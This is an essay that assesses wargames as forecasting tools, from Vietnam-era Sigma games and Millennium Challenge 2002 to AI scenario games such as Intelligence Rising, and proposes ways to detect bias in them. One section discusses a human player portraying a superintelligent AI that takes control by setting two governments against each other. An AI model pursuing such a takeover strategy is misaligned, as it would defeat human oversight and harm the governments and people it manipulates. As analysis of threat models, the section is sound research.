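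Armstrong collected most of the role-play forecasts in Green's 2002 paper. He also obtained an assurance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers, because he feared they would otherwise reject such an unwelcome result. He explains this openly in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002). He also asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work, which would be more useful than another study by him and Green.

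Some support comes from other researchers. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and 65% obeyed to the end. Psychology students had expected about 1% to do so. When another researcher had people act out the experiment, knowing it wasn't real, 80% obeyed fully, which was much closer to the real result than the students' estimate. Armstrong found seven such attempts to reproduce well-known experiments through role-play, and six gave similar results.

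Green and Armstrong's experiments are better evidence for trusting a game's next move than its final outcome, because their subjects forecast one decision at a time and a game about AGI involves many in sequence. At 62% accuracy per decision, players would get five in a row right only 9% of the time, though the students who only thought about the roles would do so 0.4% of the time.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

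Armstrong counts the Sigma games among role-play's successes. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran them between 1962 and 1967 to explore what would happen if the United States became more deeply involved in Vietnam. The record for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game on 6–9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. In another game later that year, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, according to the press article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. The United States began sustained bombing a few months after that game.

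*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, Hoover Institution, 2024) describes findings that stayed remarkably consistent as the scenarios and players changed. The American teams tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The director of a 1964 game concluded that the North could probably withstand any air and commando raids South Vietnam could carry out, and keep up the pressure. The report on the April 1964 game warned that the policy would need strong backing from Congress and the public. As early as 1962, players had concluded that American troops sent into such a war would "be there for some time".

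The Hoover Institution's account of a 2024 discussion goes further, crediting the games with predicting the dates on which America would begin bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, a force of up to 500,000 troops, and the unrest at home. The series continued until 1967, so a reader would need to know which game produced each prediction and when. A forecast from 1966 that bombing would fail deserves much less credit than one from 1964. The dates may also have come from the organisers, who would normally write a game's calendar, rather than from the players.

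The same doubt applies to the main finding. The April game used free adjudication, meaning the organisers ruled on results by judgement. The American players chose to bomb, but whether the bombing worked in the game depended on the umpires' opinion and the determination of the people playing North Vietnam. The umpires were right, but they could have given the same opinion in a memo. In Green and Armstrong's sense, the correct forecast was that Washington would bomb. This is less impressive, because some of the players were officials who were already considering it.

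The games also had gaps. In 1966 the organisers pointed out that public opinion might matter more than the American team had allowed for, so even players with access to the best information had underrated it. The warning that Washington couldn't control escalation was only half right. The United States was drawn into a huge ground war, but the fighting never became a direct war with China or the Soviet Union. Because the American teams kept returning to air power, the games offered far more evidence about why bombing would fail than about what might have worked.

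The results did persuade some people. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. General Curtis LeMay, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed the games as useless or biased. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put too much emphasis on emotion and too little on rational calculations of damage.

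These men's objection was self-serving, but nobody could refute it from the games alone, because the umpires had decided how well bombing worked. A better record might have helped, such as one that gave the evidence behind each ruling and showed what would have happened if the bombing had done twice as much damage. Even that might not have been enough. The historian Mark Moyar argued at the Hoover discussion that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative, in which one Asian country after another fell to communism, would be far worse. A president who believes that can accept a game's forecast and still go to war. Officials also ignored RAND's interviews with captured Viet Cong fighters, which described a highly motivated enemy, so the problem wasn't unique to games.

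### The games nobody remembers

People still discuss the Sigma games because they seem to have been right. Green tells a similar story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the players' behaviour because it clashed so badly with their own beliefs, and a manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". Executives who ignored a game that turned out to be wrong would have no reason to tell anyone.

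If military staffs and companies ran 500 games and each had a 4% chance of resembling later events by luck, about 20 would seem to have predicted them. A historian who collected only those 20 would have no evidence that games predict anything. Washington and Lee's mock conventions are more trustworthy because their record includes the failures. Up to 1984 they had named the right candidate 13 times out of 18, which is respectable but no better than polling in the years when people could compare the two.

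Jacquelyn Schneider, who has worked to make the Sigma records available, warned the Hoover audience against calling a game good because it correctly predicted the future. She values games for what they reveal about the players' reasoning and beliefs. By that standard, Sigma's most useful result may be that American teams kept choosing to bomb after earlier games had gone badly, a pattern a planner could have noticed at the time.

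### Intelligence Rising and events up to December 2026

AI games don't yet have a record like the conventions'. For a fair test, an independent group would list decisions that governments and companies will soon face, with the options for each, and collect forecasts from players and scenario writers before the decisions were made. If each method produced one forecast per decision, about 55 decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between acting out roles (60%) and students thinking about them (33%). The facilitators of Intelligence Rising described patterns from 43 games but made no such list, so anyone comparing those patterns with the news has to decide afterwards what counts as a match.

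The designers' clearest success and clearest miss both come from choices they made before play. Their deliberately fast technology schedule came closer to real progress up to 2024 than their own forecasts did. But they usually cast the leading American company as Alphabet or Microsoft and treated start-ups as side events. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both of which began as start-ups. Alphabet is still near the front, so the casting wasn't foolish. Players could do little to correct it, because a team assigned to Alphabet couldn't found a start-up like Anthropic. A scenario writer could have made the same mistake, but could have corrected it in an afternoon.

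No team in Intelligence Rising held back radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

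OpenAI's decision is weak evidence for or against the game, because the game's record is consistent with a company delaying an ordinary model or releasing it on time. GPT-6.1 Astra was one model in a quick succession, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, whereas the teams that refused to wait were about to deploy a technology that could win the game outright. The decision looks more like the pauses that some teams made earlier in the game. A delay of a few weeks would also be too short to show up in a two-year turn. OpenAI's decision does show that internal standards can stop a release, and the game's published rules have no equivalent of a safety chief who can block one.

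The game's portrayal of national blocs is easier to compare with real events, because it doesn't depend on the last turn. Chinese players acted almost as one team, while American governments often had to offer companies concessions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved similar friction, but the government made no concessions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

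The American government had thus acted against one of the country's leading AI developers instead of courting it or taking it over. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's. The game usually represented all such resistance with a single dice roll, and only when the American team tried to nationalise a company. But one dispute can't show that the pattern is wrong, because the government may still come to terms with Anthropic and can work with other companies in the meantime.

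American companies have also been adopting technology from the rival bloc. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but their use has alarmed some American legislators. In Intelligence Rising, technology often passed between the US and China through theft, whereas Chinese developers released these models freely.

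The usual four teams were unlikely to make this move, because no player represented a business whose only interest was buying the cheapest model that worked. It doesn't settle whether the developers themselves will side with their governments, since Airbnb and DoorDash aren't racing to build AGI.

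## How design, players and reporting bias the results

A bias in a wargame pushes the results the same way in every session, so playing more sessions evens out lucky dice and eccentric players but doesn't remove the bias. Organisers can often predict which way a feature of their game will bias the results, and can test the prediction by changing that feature and playing again.

### Late starts and short turns

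When a game begins shortly before a crisis, players can't use slow ways of preventing it. Suppose governments need 18 months to build a system for verifying a pause in AI training. If play begins nine months before superintelligence, no team can finish the system, so any pause will have to depend on trust. Teams will turn to faster options, such as sabotage, nationalisation or speeding up AI development. A late start therefore makes force and haste look normal and diplomacy look naive, although the organisers have shown only that diplomacy fails when it starts nine months before superintelligence.

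The AI Futures Project's exercise is open to this bias because it starts in April 2027. The choice is reasonable, since anyone who wants to study decisions in a crisis has to start in one. But the organisers could test its effect by starting half of their groups 18 months earlier in the same world. If those groups often reached a verified pause, the late start would explain many of the failures.

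Short turns also limit players' time to think, which affects negotiation most. In Intelligence Rising, two years pass in about 30 minutes. Perla and McGrady (2011) point out in *Why Wargaming Works* that designers can speed up the events in a game but not the players' thinking. Diplomats with two years could draft a treaty, consult engineers about verification and win over allies, whereas players may have time for only one proposal and one reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when races led to talks near the end of a game, the states were under time pressure and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides.

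But short turns can also make governments look too capable. A team can write "nationalise the company" in ten seconds and skip months of legislation and lawsuits. Short turns favour actions that one team can order over those that need agreement. To test the effect of time pressure, organisers could give some groups twice as long for each turn, or let teams exchange messages for a week between turns. If treaties then became common, short turns probably caused many of the earlier failures to agree.

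Convenience also influences how fast AI advances in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that fast progress kept the geopolitical situation fairly familiar to their players. A designer who spread the same advances over 40 years would have to invent several generations of leaders, and players would have even less idea how those leaders might behave.

### The last turn

Players usually know roughly when a session will end, and this alone can make them break treaties. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit AI training, and in every round each secretly chooses whether to comply or cheat. If both comply, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government scores more by cheating whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both comply than if they both cheat.

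Repetition can make compliance worthwhile. Suppose each government threatens to cheat for ever if the other cheats once. A government that cheats gains 2 points immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 points in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). Complying pays at least as well as cheating when

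2 × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

The table shows the expected total score of a government whose rival complies until somebody cheats.

| Chance of another round | Always comply | Cheat from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 |

In a round that everyone knows is the last, *p* is zero and the threat cannot be carried out. Over four turns, two governments that always comply score 12 each. If only one of them cheats on the last turn, it scores 14. If both cheat on that turn, they score 10 each, but neither could have gained by complying alone. Only the number of turns left changed during this game, but an observer who saw three peaceful turns followed by a broken treaty might conclude that treaties fail as AI becomes powerful.

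Players who think several turns ahead would cheat even earlier. Both sides will cheat in the fourth turn, so good behaviour in the third earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. A fixed ending can affect play even if players don't think that far ahead.

A fixed ending can also make players rush to deploy near the end. On the last turn, a company gains nothing from safety research that would take effect a turn later, and it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation or keep an ally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, hasty late agreements often led to defections and then to conflict "in the closing minutes". Companies trying to reach RTAI, the game's most advanced AI, often ignored safety until the end.

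These endings fit the calculation, but the session's time limit may not have caused them. RTAI tended to arrive at about the time the session ended, and in reality its arrival might work like a last round. A government that expects a rival's AI to make retaliation impossible has little reason to keep a treaty the day before deployment. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's online race also often chose unsafe development from the start, even though they didn't know when they would finish.

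Organisers can separate the effect of the technology from the effect of a known final turn by making the game's length unpredictable. After the fourth turn and each later one, the facilitator could roll a six-sided die and end the game on a 1 or a 2. The chance of another turn would then be two-thirds, which is enough to sustain the treaty above. The game would last two more turns on average, but at least five more 13% of the time, so organisers would need to allow extra time. If teams still broke treaties just before RTAI arrived, the technology would be a more likely cause than the approaching end of the game.

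### Facilitators and Millennium Challenge 2002

A facilitator's rulings tend to push a game towards what the facilitator believes or wants to teach. In *Article Review 157*, a review of wargaming research, Tecott (2022) warns that adjudicators often work in a hurry, in private and with goals of their own, and that some steer the game without admitting it. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising were close in age and had similar academic affiliations. Facilitators also recruit new ones through their professional networks, so even a larger team might share the same assumptions.

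Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-documented example of organisers restricting free play. The US Joint Forces Command ran it partly to assess a new way of fighting that it called "rapid decisive operations". Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, surprised the American side with couriers and light signals. He listed his objections to the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024.

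The restrictions began before play. The controllers, who acted as facilitators, skipped 17 days in which the Blue team's ships and troops entered the region. Red had planned to use those days to lay mines and fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. Starting the game after Blue's forces had arrived therefore favoured Blue.

Red then struck first by air, sea and missile. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who reviewed the attack judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

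From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions for Red's forces to another officer, bypassing Van Riper. The controllers later had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, the controllers wrote his location into the script each day until a planned raid killed him.

The controllers had practical reasons for some of this. Real troops were taking part on a fixed schedule, and the simulation had to match their movements. The military-history blog Naval Gazing (2018) also argues that Red succeeded largely because of faults in the simulation. The software couldn't cope with civilian air traffic, so the organisers switched off the model of the ships' defences. The simulation also placed the ships close to shore because the live part of the exercise required it, and this gave Red an unrealistically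 easy shot. The blog concludes that carrying on without a reset would have been foolish, but concedes that the official report doesn't attribute the fleet's loss to these faults.

Van Riper's report corrects for one fault, which prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down weapons launched from aircraft. Removing every hit by those weapons saved only one ship. The correction doesn't deal with the ships' positions, and Van Riper was hardly a neutral judge of Red's victory, so the size of Red's success remains doubtful. The scripting afterwards is much better documented, because the report reproduces some of the controllers' messages.

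The organisers wanted to assess a method of fighting as well as train thousands of people. Resetting the game so that training could continue was sensible, but the method's success against an enemy they controlled is weak evidence of how it would do against an enemy free to choose its own actions. They could have published Red's attack as the simulation recorded it, and the later events as a separate exercise with a scripted enemy.

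The design also made war almost inevitable. Blue gave Red an ultimatum with a deadline and rejected its attempts to open talks, and Van Riper says Red saw no choice but to strike. In his report, he accepts that the organisers needed a battle and so couldn't have let negotiations succeed. Because they had decided this in advance, the exercise isn't evidence that such standoffs lead to war. AI wargames have the same problem if facilitators give treaties poor odds because a quiet ending would disappoint the participants.

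For an AI game, the simplest remedy is for two facilitators to separately write down the odds of each action, with a reason, before anyone rolls. The gap between their figures shows how much the odds depend on opinion. Tecott suggests that military models could inform rulings about battles. Similarly, security engineers could estimate in advance how often an attempt to steal model weights would succeed.

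### Officials, students and safety researchers

In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) see the main strength of wargames in their "ecological validity", meaning that players behave much as people do in the real world. According to Tecott, one reason they give is that elite players, such as officials and officers, resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do, though they offer this as a proposition to test. Andrew Reddie's 2024 lecture slides for ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, still list the difference between elite and non-elite play as an open question.

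Experience probably matters most when a decision depends on knowing how an institution works. A student playing the president might seize an AI company by decree, whereas a former White House lawyer would know which law to use and who would sue. Experience may matter less in a bargain that anyone can understand. Green's students, for example, did fairly well with familiar kinds of dispute. For AI exercises, this suggests using officials to find out what a government could do, and accepting a wider range of players for questions such as whether two sides can agree on how to share a benefit.

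Players recruited from AI safety circles know the technology and take misalignment seriously, so they probably put AI ahead of a president's other business. They are likely to talk more about safety and agree to more ambitious treaties than a real cabinet would. They may also expect a race and start one early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. Players also knew more about AI risk in later years, which shifted the games towards races and coordination. Differences between the early and late games may therefore come from the players rather than from events.

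To correct for the players' bias, organisers can run the same game with different groups, such as officials, investors and safety researchers. If only the safety researchers proposed a pause, readers would know that the idea came from them. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, describes comparing small numbers of games in this way to study how people respond when a rival shoots down an aircraft. So few games can't provide statistical proof, but they can reveal a trend.

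### Playing China

Mirror-imaging, or playing an unfamiliar actor as if it reasoned like oneself, affected even the professional controllers who ran Millennium Challenge. Van Riper's report says they assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept, once Blue had destroyed its other communications. Red had planned to avoid interception by using couriers and orders agreed in advance. The controllers gave up their assumption only after detailed briefings.

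In an AI game, mirror-imaging can distort how players portray China in more than one way. American players might assume that Beijing values a lead in AI as much as Washington does, and so produce a symmetrical race. Players who know that China differs but don't know how may fall back on a stereotype, such as a government that is always patient and united. Many of Intelligence Rising's players were more comfortable in Western roles. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert military Red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews", so adding a few China specialists won't remove the bias entirely.

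Downes-Martin (2019), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, proposes that analysts note beside each move how much credible expertise the team had. For example, they might note beside "China rejects inspections" that nobody on the team had worked on Chinese arms control. Organisers could also put the same decision to three separate groups of China specialists. If all three reject inspections, analysts can have some confidence in the move. If the groups split, a game with only one team playing China has shown just one of the possible answers. Running the game in China with Chinese players would be better still, though officials there might be careful about what they revealed.

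### Playing without real stakes

Wargame players don't suffer real losses. Tecott considers it a leap to assume that they would behave like policymakers who expected millions of deaths. Perla and McGrady add that a game lets people behave in ways they would avoid in real life, because "it's only a game". This most likely makes players bolder, which, along with the victory conditions, may partly explain why players used nuclear weapons in a few games of Intelligence Rising.

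The bias can also be toward caution, because officials who play in front of colleagues have reputations to protect and may choose options they can easily defend afterwards. A frightened leader with little sleep and incomplete information might be more reckless than either these officials or other players.

Prizes can make players try harder, but they can't make them afraid of a war. Organisers could at least ask players to sign their decisions and defend them to experienced officials afterwards, then check whether this changes what later groups choose. Even then, a game is better evidence that an option exists than that a leader would dare to use it.

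### A person as a superintelligence

A person can't reliably invent the plans of something far more intelligent, so a game understates the AI's abilities if it limits the AI to its human player's ideas. The facilitator can instead announce that the AI has found a brilliant way to win, but this may overstate its abilities, and the result then comes from the facilitator's decision rather than from play.

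Despite the first error, a game can still be informative when the AI wins. If an ordinary person playing the AI, with no special powers, takes control by setting two governments against each other, the governments' plans have a weakness that a better player could also exploit. A win for the governments is weak evidence that their plans would stop a more capable AI, because their opponent was a person with half an hour to think.

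Organisers can give the AI player some of a superintelligence's advantages without deciding the outcome. Five people could play the AI together, with twice as long for each turn. They could read the other teams' secret orders, to represent excellent espionage, or choose their move after seeing everyone else's, to represent foresight. If organisers add these advantages one at a time, they can see which ones the human teams survive. Researchers could then ask how likely a real system is to have each one.

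### Why players believe what they have played

Perla and McGrady argue that games persuade more strongly than books or films because players have to act. A reader who doubts a story can put it down, but a player who doubts that an attack is under way must still respond to it, explain the response to others and deal with the consequences. The player remembers the choice as a personal experience, and that memory can influence later decisions even if the choice was based on false information.

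Perla and McGrady have little evidence for this and rely mainly on theories of narrative and research on how people read fiction. They describe an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first American president. They admit that this doesn't prove much, and the students were reading, not playing a game. They also discuss President Clinton, who became alarmed about biological terrorism in 1998 after reading Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*. The White House ran a game on the subject at about the same time. Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism, but their account doesn't separate the novel's effect on him from the game's.

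Dark Winter, an exercise held in June 2001, is a clearer example of a convincing game with a faulty premise. Former officials and other leaders responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infects three others. Nunn later told Congress about the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said he had concluded from the game that the country was unprepared.

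He may well have been right, but the players' desperation came largely from a rate the designers had picked. The designers acknowledged that the choice was hard, since too low a rate would also have misled people. In an AI game, assumptions about the speed of progress or the AI's power to persuade people can have the same effect. Facilitators could end by listing such assumptions and asking players which decisions they would change if each were false.

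Games also mislead by what they leave out. Perla and McGrady call a game in which nobody on the players' own side misbehaves a "sanitary fantasy". Their example is the abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American troops at Abu Ghraib. The abuse changed how the Arab world saw the United States, but few designers would have included it in an Iraq wargame. An AI company's own exercise might likewise omit an executive who hides a failed safety test from the board. Such omissions make institutions look more reliable than they are. Letting an outsider add these events would help.

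Reporting can make the errors worse, because dramatic games are easier to remember and more interesting to describe. Suppose an organiser runs 20 games, four of which end in war, and writes about only the five most exciting. Readers may find a war in four of the five accounts, although only a fifth of the games ended in one.

### AI companies rehearse a disaster

In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were planning for "the day after" a major AI disaster. The companies reportedly expected one within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Wilkins (2026) writes in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that the companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the exercises also covered a political revolt against the companies. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a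 range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) considers this a repeat of thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity, in which people treated catastrophe as certain, assumed that the public would panic, and expected Washington to act only after the disaster or out of fear of it. Journalists then took the existence of a scenario as evidence of the threat, because serious people were worried. Lawson thinks company exercises can work as sophisticated marketing, and that the intended audience is Congress. According to Axios, the companies' planning included "racing to educate members of Congress".

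Lawson also points to the record of earlier predictions, such as the Iranian cyberattacks in RAND's exercises of the mid-1990s. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks to have been Iran's least effective response so far. This is a fair reason to be cautious about vivid scenarios, but it is only one war, and the results Iranian hackers have achieved don't establish what an advanced AI could do.

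A company's stake in a scenario is a good reason to ask what the scenario assumes, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. A power company that rehearses a blackout may want a subsidy, but it still needs to know whom to call when the power fails. Lawson accepts that contingency planning matters, and agrees with Eisenhower that "planning is indispensable" even when plans are useless.

Perla and McGrady make the stronger case for rehearsing unlikely disasters. They want designers to choose events more for their consequences than their probability, so that leaders get used to deciding under stress, whatever happens. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a hurricane game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 didn't seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

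Rehearsing for an unlikely event can be worthwhile because exercises are cheap. If a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity has a 1% chance of happening this year, and practice would reduce the damage by $500 million, the expected saving is $5 million. That justifies a $1 million exercise. At the same odds, a law that cost $20 billion would have to prevent more than $2 trillion in damage to be worthwhile. An exercise can't establish those odds, so a company that uses one to argue for a law needs separate evidence that the attack is likely.

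### Checking a report on a game

Four practices would let readers judge most of these biases for themselves:

- Vary the starting state, so that some groups begin early enough to prevent the crisis.
- Change the facilitators and the players, and keep a record of who took part in each session.
- Publish every run, including the dull ones, with the odds behind each important ruling.
- Record predictions before play, both the organisers' own and those of outsiders who have read only the rules.

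An organiser could combine the first two in 16 sessions by running every combination of early or late start, two facilitators and two kinds of players, such as officials and safety researchers, twice. If treaties held in seven of the eight early-start games but only one of the eight late-start games, the gap would be hard to attribute to luck, which would produce one at least that wide about 1% of the time. Luck would produce a gap at least as wide as five to three 62% of the time. Sixteen sessions are therefore enough to detect a large bias but not a moderate one.

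Predictions from outsiders who have read only the rules help to show what the players contributed. If the outsiders expected nine games out of ten to end in a race, and nine did, the players may have added little to what the designers wrote. If they expected most treaties to collapse but most survived, the organisers should find out what the players did to save them.
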